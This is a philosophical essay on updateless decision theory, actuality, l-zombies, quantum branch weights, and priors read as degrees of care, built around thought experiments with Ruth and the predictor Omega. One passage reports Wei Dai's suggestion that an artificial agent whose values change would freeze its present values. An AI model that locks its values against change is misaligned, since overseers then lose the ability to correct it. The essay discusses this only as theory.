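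Wei Dai shows how this leads to conflict without any coin or predictor. Suppose that after the copying, one of the women can choose between one unit of pleasure for herself and two units for the other. Before the copying, Ruth regards both women as her own future, so she would want the larger total and hence the two units. But the woman who chooses will take the one unit if she is selfish. Ruth would therefore want to change herself into some other kind of agent before the copying.

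The constant-weight view doesn't explain this choice. Both copies are in the actual world, so λ discounts neither, and if Ruth has no further bias the formula ranks the two units higher. To represent a selfish agent, the formula would need to discount other people, but λ only discounts other worlds. In Omega's offer both discounts could apply, because the winner of the prize lives in another world and, if Lewis is right about counterparts, is also a different person.

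In the same 2014 exchange, Wei Dai mentioned the alternative that an agent's utility might have two parts, one concerned with other people, which never updates, and one concerned with herself, which changes as she makes observations. Suppose that Omega asks for $100 of a hospital's money and would have given the hospital $101 after heads. If Ruth has nothing to gain or lose herself, only the part that never updates applies, so she should pay. On the constant-weight view, she should refuse unless λ is above 99.5%, just as she would with her own money. People who would pay on the hospital's behalf but not on their own are selfish in an ordinary way, and needn't have any view about which worlds are actual.

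Once Ruth's concern has shrunk to the tails-world, she could freeze her values or try to rewind them. Wei Dai suggests that an artificial agent whose values change in this way would judge by its present values and freeze them. If Ruth froze λ at 0.1, she would still refuse $1,000 offers about coins that have already landed, but would arrange to accept them for coins not yet tossed. A human being can also ask whether her values should ever have changed. If she decides that the change was a mistake, she can try to rewind it, which for Ruth means setting λ back to 1. But rewinding past her first observation would leave her with no selfishness at all, and few people would call that correcting an error. Wei Dai didn't claim to know which course is right.

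A contributor to the discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* points out that if freezing is common, only a tiny fraction of all decisions would still involve updating on one's own existence, because agents who rewrite themselves would have stopped updating this way long ago. This would be strange if such updating were correct for everybody, but less strange if it were correct only for agents with indexical values, which refer to "me" or "my world" rather than to a person or place described neutrally. Ruth's extra concern for the actual world would be an indexical value if by "actual" she means only that the world is hers.

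## A decision-maker who may not be in the actual world

On the constant-weight view, Ruth should give extra weight to the actual world, so she has to know which world that is. David Lewis thought that someone who believes that there are many worlds, and that one of them is specially actual, isn't entitled to assume that it is her own.

### How anyone could know that she is actual

Lewis (1970), in *Anselm and actuality*, concluded that on such a view either we know in some "utterly mysterious" way that we are actual or we don't know it at all. He argued again in his 1986 book that if only one world is absolutely actual, most people across all the worlds live in other ones, so we would be remarkably lucky to live in it. Nothing we could observe would show that we do. "Unactualized dollars buy no less unactualized bread", he wrote. Bricker sets out the argument in steps, which for Ruth are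 as follows.

1. Other worlds contain people with exactly the same experiences and other evidence as Ruth.
2. Ruth is absolutely actual, and some of those people are not.
3. So nothing in Ruth's evidence rules out that she is merely possible.
4. So Ruth doesn't know that she is actual.

Lewis found step 4 absurd and rejected absolute actuality. Actualists avoid the argument by denying step 1. Bricker accepts both premises but still wants to say that Ruth knows she is actual. He adds that the argument doesn't depend on luck, because it would be just as strong if nearly everyone were actual and Ruth had only one merely possible double.

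One reply is to accept step 4 as a philosophical doubt that people may ignore in ordinary conversation, like the deceiving demon in Fischer's comparison. Bricker thinks doubts about actuality can't be confined to philosophy in the same way. To regain her ordinary knowledge that she is actual, Ruth would have to ignore every merely possible person. If only one world is actual, that would leave no possibilities in which she is wrong, and she would count as knowing every fact about her world.

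Another reply comes from Bricker's answer to a different argument of Lewis's. Lewis argued that actuality must be relative because which world is actual is contingent, and contingent matters vary from world to world. Bricker distinguishes what is true *at* a world (how the world represents things) from what is true *of* it (how the world is). Every world represents itself as actual, even if only one of them is. This makes actuality contingent without making it relative, but it doesn't help Ruth, because her double's world also represents itself as actual.

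Bricker then asks his critics a similar question. Most of them believe in sets, so how do they know that they aren't sets themselves? Ruth might answer that she has a location and sets don't. But a baseball team is plausibly a set of players, and the team is wherever the players are. She might answer that she weighs 65 kilograms. But for all anyone knows, a set has the combined mass of its members. The set of Ruth's smallest parts would then weigh as much as she does, and it may also be wondering whether it is a set. According to Bricker, nobody takes this worry seriously because anyone who understands the word "individual", meaning a thing that is not a set, already knows that it applies to herself.

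He treats "actual" in the same way. Part of the concept is that Ruth is actual, and that anything of the same fundamental kind as her is too. The concept is therefore indexical, as Lewis said, and Ruth knows trivially that it applies to her. But the property it picks out need not be relative. Similarly, people fix what "water" refers to by the stuff in their own rivers and lakes, but being H₂O is not a relation to anybody.

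Ruth's merely possible double also says "I am actual", and whether she is right depends on which version of Bricker's theory is true. On the creation version, at least as he develops it, merely possible things form a fundamental kind of their own. The double's word "actual" picks out that kind, so she is right. On the transformation version, which he prefers, only actual things share a special property, and merely possible things lack it. The double's word then picks out nothing, and she is mistaken, even though she has the same evidence and concepts as Ruth and reasons equally well. Bricker can only say that Ruth, unlike her double, has the right perspective. He calls this "epistemic chauvinism" and thinks people are committed to it anyway. For example, he claims to know that no contradiction is true, although some philosophers disagree and he has no argument that would move them.

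This might make knowledge too easy to get. Someone could define a word so that it applies to her and only to people who won last night's lottery, then conclude without checking that she won. Bricker answers that such words work only for fundamental kinds of thing, and lottery winners are not one. This rules out the lottery argument, but it doesn't give Ruth a way to check that she isn't the one who is mistaken. If she were the double, she would reason the same way and be equally confident.

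The philosopher Peter Forrest once suggested a quicker solution on the modal realist's behalf, which is that merely possible people have no conscious experience. Ruth's headache would then prove that she is actual. Bricker calls this solution desperate. Some possible world differs from ours only in the position of one electron in a distant, lifeless galaxy, and it is hard to believe that moving the electron would leave everyone on Earth unconscious.

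### Which world gets the extra weight

Ruth might have a special concern for *her own* world, whatever its status. Lewis's argument then doesn't undermine her concern, because she knows that she is in her own world. But her reasoning no longer depends on absolute actuality, and a merely possible Ruth has just as good a reason to favour her own surroundings. If Ruth is instead concerned for the world that is absolutely actual, her doubts about whether she is in it matter a great deal.

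Suppose Omega's prize is $1,000, the coin has landed tails, and Ruth gives other worlds a tenth of their prior weight. If she is certain that her world is the actual one, paying is worth −$45 under the constant-weight formula, so she refuses. Now suppose she thinks she may be a merely possible woman looking at a merely possible coin, while the actual coin landed heads. She then learns from seeing tails how the coin landed in her world, but not how it landed in the actual world. If s is her probability that the tails-world is the actual one, paying is worth $945 − $990 × s. She should pay unless s is above about 95.5%.

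If Lewis's argument leaves Ruth with no evidence about whether she is actual, s stays at one half, where it was before the toss. Paying is then worth $450, the same as before the toss, and the two values match for every λ. Complete doubt about being actual therefore makes an agent on the constant-weight view behave exactly like an updateless one.

Bricker's account removes the doubt and brings s back to 1. On the transformation version, however, Ruth's merely possible double also sets s to 1, and she is wrong. Usually her mistake harms nobody actual, but Omega's offer is different. If the actual coin landed heads, the actual Ruth gets the prize only if she would have paid after tails. She would not have paid if she is disposed to conclude, on seeing tails, that the coin actually landed tails. Her double does not cause the loss, because nothing in one world can affect another. The actual Ruth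 loses the prize because she shares her double's way of reasoning, and she loses it in exactly the cases where that reasoning would have gone wrong.

### People who exist only as computations

Benja Fallenstein arrived at the same difficulty by thinking about computer programs. In philosophy, a zombie is a human body that behaves normally but has no conscious experience. Fallenstein's "l-zombie", short for "logical zombie", is a human being who could have existed but doesn't. There is a program that would compute all her thoughts, including "I think, therefore I am", but nobody ever runs it, so nobody has those thoughts. Fallenstein suspected that there are no l-zombies, because in an infinite universe every physically possible human brain probably exists somewhere, but thought this too uncertain to rely on.

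Suppose Ruth wonders whether she is an l-zombie. If she can't use her own experience as evidence, she should conclude that she almost certainly is one, because a universe of limited size contains only a tiny fraction of the experiences that are mathematically possible. Pointing out that her world seems to obey simple laws doesn't help, because her memories of the evidence for those laws could also be part of a program that nobody runs.

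Fallenstein provisionally answered that Ruth should use the evidence anyway. If she does, all the l-zombies who reason the same way will wrongly conclude that they exist. But nobody experiences those mistaken thoughts, and the thought "I exist" is true whenever somebody does experience it. Bricker also says that Ruth is right and her double is wrong, but he has more to explain because he thinks the double is really thinking.

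This answer depends on the l-zombies' mistakes being harmless, and Fallenstein constructed a case in which they are not. Omega tells Ruth that it tossed a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads, and that it landed heads. She can now have Omega either destroy humanity or save it for good by creating an artificial intelligence that looks after human interests. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have predicted what she would choose after heads and done the opposite.

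| Ruth's policy after heads | Heads (1 in 1,000) | Tails (999 in 1,000) | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose rescue | humanity survives | humanity dies | 1/1,000 |
| Choose destruction | humanity dies | humanity survives | 999/1,000 |

An agent who updates on heads chooses rescue, which is then certain to succeed. An updateless agent chooses destruction. An agent on the constant-weight view also chooses destruction if λ is just over 50%, since everything she cares about in the actual world is at stake. Choosing destruction is much harder to ask of anyone than handing over $100.

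Fallenstein argued for destruction by considering what would have happened if the coin had landed tails. Omega would never have told anyone that it landed heads, so the Ruth who hears this would be an l-zombie. Omega would still have acted on a prediction of her choice, so what she would have chosen would have determined what happened to real people. Ruth's reasoning, considered as a program, receives the same input whether she is conscious or an l-zombie. It can't use "I am conscious, so the coin landed heads" to tell the two cases apart, since it would produce that sentence in both. It has to return the same answer in both cases, and tails was 999 times as likely as heads.

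Another reason for Ruth to choose destruction is that she would have gained by committing to it in advance, and in 2010 Fallenstein had argued that this was the only reason. In a variation of the case, Omega tossed the coin a million years ago and would also have turned the star Alpha Centauri purple if it had landed tails. Ruth has always known that Alpha Centauri isn't purple, so there was no time in her life when she would have gained by committing to destruction. The argument from commitment therefore doesn't apply, but the argument from l-zombies still does, because an l-zombie would also "remember" an ordinary star. Fallenstein later came to think that destruction was probably the right choice even in this case.

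Some readers doubted that Omega could predict an l-zombie's choice without bringing her to life. If Omega worked through her thoughts step by step, it would in effect be running the program. The tails-world would then contain a conscious simulation of Ruth, and she could reason as she would about any other simulation. One commenter imagined a man who insists that his software doesn't run other programs but only works out what they would have printed, which amounts to running them. But a prediction may need much less. Someone who has seen a program turn 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200 can predict what it will do with 10,000 without running it. Fallenstein's case requires Omega to predict Ruth's choice by a shortcut of this kind.

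Another commenter objected that a program nobody runs doesn't conclude anything, so no l-zombie is ever wrong about being conscious. If so, Ruth can be certain that she isn't one, because she is thinking. This seems right, but it doesn't refute all of Fallenstein's argument. There is a fact about what the program would return, just as there is a fact about a digit of pi that nobody has calculated, and Omega's prediction depends on that fact. Ruth can therefore be certain that she is conscious and that the coin landed heads, and also that humanity would have survived a toss of tails only if she is disposed to choose destruction. The l-zombie then gives her no reason to doubt which world she is in, so she needs some other reason to care about the people in the tails-world.

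A reader of a later post by Fallenstein pressed this point with the case of someone who cares whether she herself enjoys a good future and is indifferent to futures in worlds she knows she isn't in. She should choose rescue after heads, and the formal rule of updateless choice does not tell her otherwise. Fallenstein agreed that a decision theory has to take an agent's values as given, but also asked what it would be reasonable to want if one *were* an l-zombie whose choice affected the real world, and answered that one would certainly not stop caring about the real world. Fallenstein's question is a good way to find out which of the two concerns a person has. On learning that she is merely possible, Ruth should sacrifice her own world for the actual one if she cares most about actual people, but not if she cares most about the people around her.

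Fallenstein adapted another case from the LessWrong contributor Psy-Kosh, in which the evidence makes tails very improbable without excluding it. Omega puts a million people in separate rooms. They all want humanity to survive and all reason alike. Omega tosses the same biased coin. After heads, it asks everyone to answer H or T, and humanity survives only if they all answer H. After tails, it asks one person at random, and humanity survives only if that person answers T.

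If Omega asks a woman for her answer, she can reason that it was certain to ask her after heads but had only a one in a million chance of asking her after tails, so the odds are now about 1,000 to 1 that the coin landed heads. Everyone else will answer as she does, so answering H seems to give humanity a 99.9% chance of survival. But if everyone follows this reasoning, humanity survives only if the coin lands heads, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If n of the million people are disposed to answer T, and n is at least 1, humanity's chance of survival is 999/1,000 × n/1,000,000, which is highest when all million are disposed to answer T.

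The benefit of being disposed to answer T comes almost entirely from worlds where Omega asks somebody else. An actual person answers the question in those worlds, so we can see why the disposition is useful without speculating about l-zombies. Even an agent who updates and counts only the effects of her own answer can conclude that she should answer T. If she expects the others to answer T, humanity is doomed after heads whatever she says, so her answer can help only after tails. But if she expects them to answer H, she should also answer H, so this reasoning doesn't guide the group to the better policy.

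### Blackmail without warning

The forum post *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* uses a case designed to rule out every ordinary reason for updateless choice. It is part of the series *Decision theory and metaphysics*, which begins by reinterpreting most of LessWrong's advice as advice about commitment. The post covers the remaining cases, where there was no chance to commit.

Omega, a near-perfect predictor, knows something embarrassing about an agent and threatens to publish it unless the agent pays $100. Making the threat has a small downside for Omega, so it would not have made it unless it had predicted that the agent would pay. The agent came into existence a moment ago (the post's example is a new AI system) and has never considered blackmail. Under functional decision theory, the agent should refuse.

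Suppose that paying would cost the agent $100, publication would cost it $1,000, and Omega is right 99% of the time. If the agent's policy is to pay, Omega threatens it 99% of the time, and it loses $99 on average. If its policy is to refuse, Omega threatens it only 1% of the time, and it loses $10 on average. Refusing is the better policy, but once the threat has arrived, refusing costs $900 more than paying. On the constant-weight view, the agent should refuse only if λ is above about 91%.

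The better policy also depends on how accurate the predictor is. The post mentions predictors who are right only 60% of the time. Against such a predictor, refusing is the better policy only if publication would cost the agent less than $150.

The fact that refusers do better on average gives everyone a reason to become a refuser before any threat arrives. The post denies that it gives a reason to an agent who is already facing one. It argues that refusing makes sense at that point only if one of three metaphysical claims is true:

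- Other branches of reality exist, and by refusing the agent prevents blackmail there.
- There is only one reality, and by refusing the agent makes it the case that Omega never threatened it.
- The agent may be the abstract computation that Omega's prediction is about, and not the creature that receives the threat.

The author is sympathetic to claims of this kind and complains only that people who defend functional decision theory leave them unstated. The post quotes two people who have been more open. The AI researcher Paul Christiano is unsure whether he is thinking about worlds that don't exist or is himself a non-existent person in the thoughts of a real world. Nate Soares, who defends functional decision theory, accepts "you're flat-out metaphysically wrong" as a fair objection to his position, but not the complaint that it passes up guaranteed payoffs.

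By itself, none of the three claims gives the agent a reason to refuse. Lewis's worlds contain the same threats whatever this agent does, so believing in other worlds gives it a reason only if its policy is the same in those worlds and it cares what happens there. (The post expresses doubt that anyone could care about such worlds without feeling that they were real.) The claim about the past is plausible only if Omega never makes mistakes, because only then is it contradictory for an agent to hear the threat and refuse. If Omega is wrong 1% of the time, an agent who does so is one of the rare refusers whom Omega misjudged, and the threat is still real.

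An agent would have an ordinary reason to refuse if it were confident enough that it was inside the computation. Refusing prevents the threat if the agent is the computation, but costs $1,000 if it is the creature. Paying costs $100 in either case, so on these figures the agent should refuse only if it is more than 90% confident of being the computation. How confident it should be depends on what it expects to do. Omega makes one prediction about each agent, so a hundred refusers correspond to a hundred computations and about one actual threat. A refuser who hears the threat, and who gives each of these positions the same probability, should be 99% confident of being a computation. A hundred payers correspond to a hundred computations and ninety-nine actual threats, so a payer should be only about 50% confident. On this way of counting, each agent has a reason to do what it already expects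 to do.

Soares has suggested a less metaphysical version. The part of the agent that makes the decision may be so simple that even a rough prediction includes it, so the agent may literally be in Omega's head. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* objects that the agent also has rich sensory experience, which a rough prediction leaves out. To think that it may be in Omega's head, the agent would have to doubt that it is having this experience at all. Descartes imagined a demon who made his experiences misleading, but he never doubted that he was having them. A commenter replied that the agent can be certain of its experience as long as it doesn't use that certainty when it decides. This is consistent, but it doesn't explain why the agent should ignore something it knows when doing so will cost it $900.

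Other replies are meant to show that refusing requires no special metaphysics. One is that causal decision theorists also consider things that don't happen. If the world is deterministic and Ruth is going to pay, her refusing is incompatible with the laws and the past, yet a causal theorist still has to ask what would happen if she refused. The author answers that a causal theorist considers only acts that Ruth could make actual by choosing them, whereas the refuser considers making her own situation impossible. The two calculations do differ in this way, but neither requires believing that what is being considered exists, just as statisticians can work out what would have happened to a field with a different fertiliser without believing in a second field.

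Another commenter argued that an agent can hold ordinary views about what exists and still judge an act good because it belongs to the best policy. The author asked in what sense the policy was best for this agent, which will be worse off. The question is fair, but it could have an ethical answer. People keep burdensome promises to the dead without believing that the dead will find out. Someone might see acting on the best policy as a similar requirement. She would then need to defend that requirement rather than a theory of other worlds. The blackmailed agent's case is harder because it hasn't promised anything.

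The most detailed reply concerns poker. A good player sometimes randomises between folding and raising, because an opponent who knew she always raised would exploit it. According to the commenter, her random choice may be to fold even when raising has the higher expected value, and game theorists still recommend folding without asking her to believe in hands she was never dealt. The author answered that poker players must consider future hands and their reputations. The commenter then imagined a single hand against an alien who will fly away at the speed of light, and the author said that anyone who recommended folding there would be misled by the familiar setting.

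The example is weaker than either of them assumed. In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing her strategy alone, so a player who randomises between folding and raising must expect the same result from both. Otherwise she would gain by always choosing the better one. Folding therefore costs her nothing on average compared with raising, while refusing costs the blackmailed agent $900. If raising has the higher expected value against the alien, the alien is not playing its equilibrium strategy, and she should raise.

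Blackmail between ordinary players is a closer comparison. Suppose the blackmailer can't predict anything. "Never threaten" and "refuse if threatened" form an equilibrium, since a threat would gain the blackmailer nothing and the victim never has to carry out her refusal. But if a threat did come, refusing would leave her worse off than paying. Many game theorists therefore reject this equilibrium and accept only those in which each player's strategy is best from every point the game could reach. By that standard, the victim would pay if threatened, so the blackmailer threatens her. The commenter is therefore right that people can assess a whole strategy without believing that every part of it will happen, but it doesn't follow from game theory that the newly created agent should carry out the part that hurts it.

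In the discussion of the post, Wei Dai pointed out a problem with using metaphysics to justify updateless choice in general. Suppose that instead of tossing a coin, Omega looks up the twentieth digit of pi, which neither it nor Ruth knew beforehand. The digit is even, so Omega asks her for $100. If it had been odd, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided she was disposed to pay. Before anyone looked, paying was worth $4,950, just as with the coin. Wei Dai thinks that updateless choice about coins fits modal realism very well, since if every possible world exists, there seems to be no reason to reduce the weight of the unobserved ones to zero. But there is no possible world in which that digit is odd, and it seems to make no sense to say that impossible worlds exist too.

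*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* suggests that Ruth might be a computation that wrongly concludes the digit is even when it is odd. That situation would at least be possible from her point of view. But Ruth can work out twenty digits of pi, and to keep her mistaken, Omega would have to falsify her arithmetic. Martín Soto, whose 2023 draft on the subject came up in the discussion, argues that there is no principled way to decide which steps of an agent's reasoning to alter. If someone checks the digit, finds that it is even and still pays, their reason can't be that a richer Ruth exists in some other possible world, because there is no such world on any of the three views of possible worlds.

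## Caring about worlds without asking which of them exist

Someone who pays Omega after seeing that the digit of pi is even can't be doing it for anyone in another possible world. She may still care how the offer would have turned out if the digit had been odd. On some views, the probabilities in the expected utility formula measure this kind of care. The weight an agent gives to a world is then part of her values, and she can settle it without deciding which worlds exist. The idea is easiest to follow in a case where both outcomes exist.

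### A coin that lands both ways

In textbook quantum mechanics, measuring a system makes it jump at random into one of several possible results. The many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, has no such jump, because every possible result occurs in some branch. Each branch has a numerical weight, and the weights add up to 1. The textbook theory treats the weight of a result as its probability, a principle called the Born rule. But if every result is certain to occur, it is unclear why the weights should matter to anyone's choices.

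Suppose Ruth is about to toss a quantum coin with a weight of 0.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails. A friend offers her a bet that wins $300 on heads and loses $100 on tails. If she accepts, one of her successors will be $300 richer and another will be $100 poorer.

In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, Greaves (2003) argues that Ruth has nothing to be uncertain about. Greaves assumes that being the same person over time consists only in the right physical and psychological connections, and both successors have those connections to Ruth. So Ruth knows that she will see heads and that she will see tails, although nobody will see both. The philosopher Simon Saunders had argued that Ruth should expect to become exactly one of the two women without knowing which, because she can't expect oblivion or expect to see two results at once. Greaves replies that a person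 can only be uncertain about a fact she doesn't know, and that there is no fact about which woman will be Ruth's only successor, because Ruth will have two.

This account starts from the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is that there will be future people suitably connected to oneself. Ruth will have two such successors, so she should care about both, and Greaves proposes that she care about each in proportion to the weight of that successor's branch. The bet is then worth 0.2 × $300 − 0.8 × $100 = −$20, so Ruth should decline it. This is the expected utility calculation with degrees of care in place of probabilities.

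Someone might object that both successors are equally real and deserve equal care. The bet would then be worth $100 and Ruth should accept. Greaves answers that equal care requires a definite number of branches, and there isn't one. Branches separate only approximately, and one can divide them more finely or more coarsely without getting the physics wrong. Suppose that heads sets off another quantum event with nine results, none of which matters to Ruth. If that makes nine heads-branches and one tails-branch, equal care raises the value of the bet to $260. The total weight of heads stays at 0.2 however one counts. (Ruth's ten breakfasts made the same trouble for giving every non-actual world one fixed weight.)

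The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace tried to prove that any rational agent must use the quantum weights. A coin with a weight of 2/3 for heads and 1/3 for tails illustrates the main idea. Someone can measure this coin indirectly by linking it to a second system in a way that produces three branches of equal weight, two with heads and one with tails. Branches of equal weight deserve equal care, so heads gets two thirds of the care. Deutsch and Wallace then assume that a rational agent doesn't mind how a measurement works as long as it measures the same thing. Heads must therefore also get two thirds when someone measures the coin directly, even though that seems to produce only one branch of each kind.

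A believer in equal care will reject that assumption, since the two methods seem to produce different numbers of successors. Greaves agrees that the assumption isn't compelling by itself. She accepts the weights as something close to a basic principle of rationality, supported by the lack of any workable rival, and compares this with ordinary self-interest. If someone asks why a person should care about whoever will have her memories and character tomorrow, the best answer may be that self-interest just is caring about that future person.

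### Whether anyone has to care in those proportions

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, asks why branch weights should matter to someone who believes that every branch is real. Ruth can give little thought to a very unlikely loser when the coin is ordinary, because she is confident that no such person will exist. But if it is a quantum coin, she knows that the loser will exist, and a low weight doesn't make the loser's pain any less real.

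Price illustrates this with a shark attack at Bondi Beach in which he loses his right leg. Surgeons offer to copy his left leg and attach the duplicate, at some small risk, and he agrees. Then he learns that they will copy his whole body, in mirror image, and take the leg from the copy. Price will have two good legs, but the copy, who will remember signing the consent form, will wake up with none. Price finds this disturbing, even when told that the copy is in a branch with very low weight.

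Price's more general argument is that rationality governs how people pursue their preferences but not which preferences they have. If all the branches exist, an agent can have preferences about the whole set of them. She might refuse to let any of her successors in the branches fall below a certain level for the sake of modest gains to the others. Suppose a bet wins $20 in branches with a total weight of 0.99 and loses $1,000 in the rest. Weighted by care, the bet is worth $9.80, but an agent who thinks of her successors as a group of people may find it unfair and decline. Price compares a parent who can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. No child gets less under the unequal will, but many people would still think it worse.

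At a conference in 2007, Greaves replied that problems of fairness concern different people, whereas everyone affected by a branching bet is a future self of the agent. Price answers that decision theory has never depended on whether the agent will be there to enjoy the outcome. Creatures who lived only long enough to make one decision could still use decision theory to choose a future for others. Price is right about decision theory, but Greaves's distinction still has some force. Most people will accept a painful hour at the dentist to avoid a year of toothache, but would hesitate to impose that hour on one person to spare someone else the year of toothache. Ruth's successors seem to fall in between, because each of them was once Ruth, but the one who loses will never get any of the winner's money.

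Defenders of the weights also point out that nobody has a good proof that people should act on ordinary probabilities. Price thinks there is nothing to prove, because a probability is a guide for acting when one doesn't know what will happen, and adopting the guide already means deciding to use it. The many-worlds interpretation removes the ignorance that made such a guide necessary. So although Greaves gives a coherent way to choose between branching bets, a person who values fairness among her successors can reject it without making a mistake in logic or physics.

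### Other branches and other possible worlds

An actualist can accept everything in the quantum case. Both branches belong to the actual world and share a past, and the winner's $300 is actual money. The constant-weight view doesn't discount either branch, since λ applies only to worlds that aren't actual. Unlike Lewis's worlds, the branches also depend on what Ruth chooses, because, as Greaves points out, her options are not themselves branches of the coin toss. If she declines the bet, there is no branch of equal standing in which another Ruth accepts it.

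A merely possible payoff has none of these features. Price says that after a successful operation on his leg alone, he would owe nothing to the unlucky patient he might have been, since he has no duty to "a Man Who Never Was". He holds that decision theory lets people care about anything that is real, and in a footnote he sets aside how this applies to other possible worlds. An actualist who follows this principle will keep her $100 when Omega's ordinary coin lands tails. Someone who believes in branches cannot dismiss the winner of a quantum toss as unreal.

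Even so, the fact that the winner is real doesn't settle what Ruth should do. Suppose Omega makes its original offer with a quantum coin whose branches have equal weight. Before the toss, the women in the heads and tails branches are both Ruth's successors, so she should want a policy of paying. After the toss, the woman in the heads branch shares a past with the woman Omega is asking for money but is not her successor. A caring measure for one's own future therefore gives Ruth no reason to pay at that point, just as updating gave her none with the ordinary coin. To pay for the other woman's sake, she must also care about someone who used to be the same person as her.

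### Four readings of a probability

If weights can express how much we care about branches, perhaps they can also express how much we care about all possible worlds. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai asks what the weights that people assign to complete world-histories mean. He has held four views on this and finds a problem with each.

- **Belief about which world is real.** Only one possible world is real, and the weights say how likely each is to be that one. But it seems arbitrary which world gets to be real, and we know nothing about the process that selects it. Most possible worlds are also lifeless, so we would be very lucky to be alive.
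- **Belief about which world I am in.** All possible worlds are real. Before I observe anything, I have no reason to think I am in one and not another, but the weights can't all be equal.
- **Degree of reality.** Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights say how real each one is. It again seems arbitrary which worlds are more real, and we know nothing about what determines this.
- **Degree of care.** All possible worlds are real, and the weights say how much I care about each. This is arbitrary too, but perhaps people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

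Wei Dai leans towards reading the weights as degrees of care. He reasons that an agent's prior should represent total ignorance, since it comes before all her evidence, but no set of weights seems able to do this.

He tests this on the universal distribution, a well-known attempt at a neutral prior. A computer reads a random string of 0s and 1s as its program, and the weight of a world-history is the chance that the computer prints it. A particular n-bit program has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of coming up, so a world that needs 20 more bits than another gets only about a millionth of its weight. The distribution strongly favours worlds with short descriptions, but the length of a description depends on the computer. Anyone who examined the weights could work out which computer had produced them, and an agent who has observed nothing could not have learned that. Perhaps evolution built some useful information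 into human genes, but the same question arises about whatever prior evolution began with.

Unlike a belief that rests on no evidence, a preference may not need any defence. Wei Dai also thinks that reading the weights as care fits updateless choice. If the weights were beliefs, it would be strange for Ruth to leave heads at one half while looking at a coin that shows tails. She can do so and still know that the coin shows tails if the weights express how much she cares about each outcome.

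A drawback of treating prior weights as degrees of care is that fewer people turn out to be mistaken. Suppose a man's prior favours worlds in which a useless medicine works, so heavily that no ordinary amount of evidence outweighs it. His weights are badly wrong if they are beliefs, but if they are degrees of care, he merely has unusual values, and other people can only say that they don't share them.

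### Leaving existence out

Wei Dai's version still includes the claim that all possible worlds are real. Some LessWrong contributors have dropped that claim. They hold that it makes no sense to ask which whole worlds exist, and that an agent's preferences don't depend on the answer.

One example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple fixed rule. Suppose someone tells Ruth that a certain starting pattern, left to run long enough, produces creatures with a civilisation, and that one of them is building a device that would destroy all the others. A computer has simulated the grid up to this point. Ruth hopes the creatures survive, and she keeps hoping when she hears that nobody will ever tell her the result. Then she learns that the simulation has stopped for good. She can still hope they survive, because what the rule would produce from that pattern is a mathematical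 fact, whether or not any computer works it out.

Finally she learns that the rule isn't simple and takes millions of bits to write down. Now she cares less about the world it generates, because she finds it better for a rich and happy world to arise from simple beginnings. She doesn't think the complicated world is less likely to exist, since she no longer thinks there is an answer to whether it exists. She can still say that London exists and Atlantis doesn't, meaning that London is somewhere in her own surroundings and Atlantis isn't.

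Someone with these preferences behaves normally. When a heavy cup slips from Ruth's hand, she moves her foot. There is a consistent set of laws under which everything falls except this cup on this occasion. If that exception adds 30 bits to the description of the laws, Ruth gives what happens under them about a billionth of the weight she gives to what happens under the ordinary laws. Most people would say that she moves her foot because she expects the cup to fall. On this view, she moves it because she cares far more about the case in which the cup falls, and a defender will ask what more there is to expecting something.

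The view doesn't seem to explain why people who expect simple laws keep succeeding. If simple worlds are not more likely, being in one looks like extraordinary luck. A defender replies that "luck" and "likely" already presuppose some way of measuring how much each world exists. This reply is consistent, but it means giving up the explanation, so Ruth can't say that the match between her preferences and her surroundings was to be expected.

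Another objection is moral. People in a world with untidy laws suffer as much as anyone else, and it seems unfair to count them a millionth as much because of their physics. One answer is to care equally about every infinite string of 0s and 1s that could serve as a program. The computer ignores everything after the end of a short program, so about a million times as many strings begin with a program that is 20 bits shorter, and its inhabitants get more care without any prejudice against the others. But this treats strings equally, which amounts to treating people equally only if each string counts as a separate copy of them. Someone who has given up asking how much of each world exists can't easily say that there are more copies of the simple worlds.

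### Why not care only about the worlds where one wins?

A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* complained that the care reading seems to permit wishful thinking. If there is no fact about which world is real, nothing seems to stop someone from giving all the weight to worlds where everything goes well. In science, a person can end up predicting their own death, and isn't allowed to avoid that prediction by choosing a more cheerful prior.

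A lottery ticket costs $1 and has one chance in ten million of winning $5 million. On ordinary weights, buying it is worth −$0.50. If Ruth gives all her weight to worlds where her ticket wins, buying it is worth $4,999,999. She has decided that nothing matters in the worlds where she loses, including her own life there, which is different from predicting that she will win.

The reply in the thread was that hardly anyone has such values. People also care about worlds where things go badly and want to improve them. They don't switch to weights that favor worlds where things go well, for the same reason that they don't assign infinite value to everything that happens. Changing their values to get a better score would not achieve anything they want now.

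The commenter then asked what was so special about simple worlds, since there are also possible worlds where people get what they want in proportion to how much of their skin they paint red. The reply was a thought experiment. Suppose someone gave you a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real and that you have to decide which ones you care about. Would you put all your money into lottery tickets? If you would go on as before, you already care more about the simple worlds. The commenter called this a good point but wasn't fully satisfied, because they had tried wishing for things and it hadn't worked, which seemed to show which kind of world was real. But the same memories also fit a world where wishes start coming true tomorrow, and experience can rule that world out only with the help of a prior that already favours simple laws.

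The reply accurately describes most people, but it doesn't show that a sincere wishful thinker would be making a mistake, and on the care reading she isn't. Her position does become very odd after the draw, because her ticket has almost certainly lost and she now lives in a world to which she gives no weight. By her own values, she has no reason to eat breakfast or get out of the way of a bus. Few people could want to be like that, but this too is a fact about what people want and doesn't show that she is mistaken.

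A more recent proposal on LessWrong is motivated by the thought that simplicity is a strange basis for concern. It has an agent divide her care among several weightings of worlds. One might favour simple worlds, another the most dramatic worlds, and another the best worlds, which she would like to make better still. Each weighting has a fixed share of her care that no discovery can increase. If a weighting has a share of 2% and space turns out to contain a hundred times as many stars as she thought, that weighting still counts for 2%. Without this limit, whichever weighting gave the largest numbers would determine everything she did.

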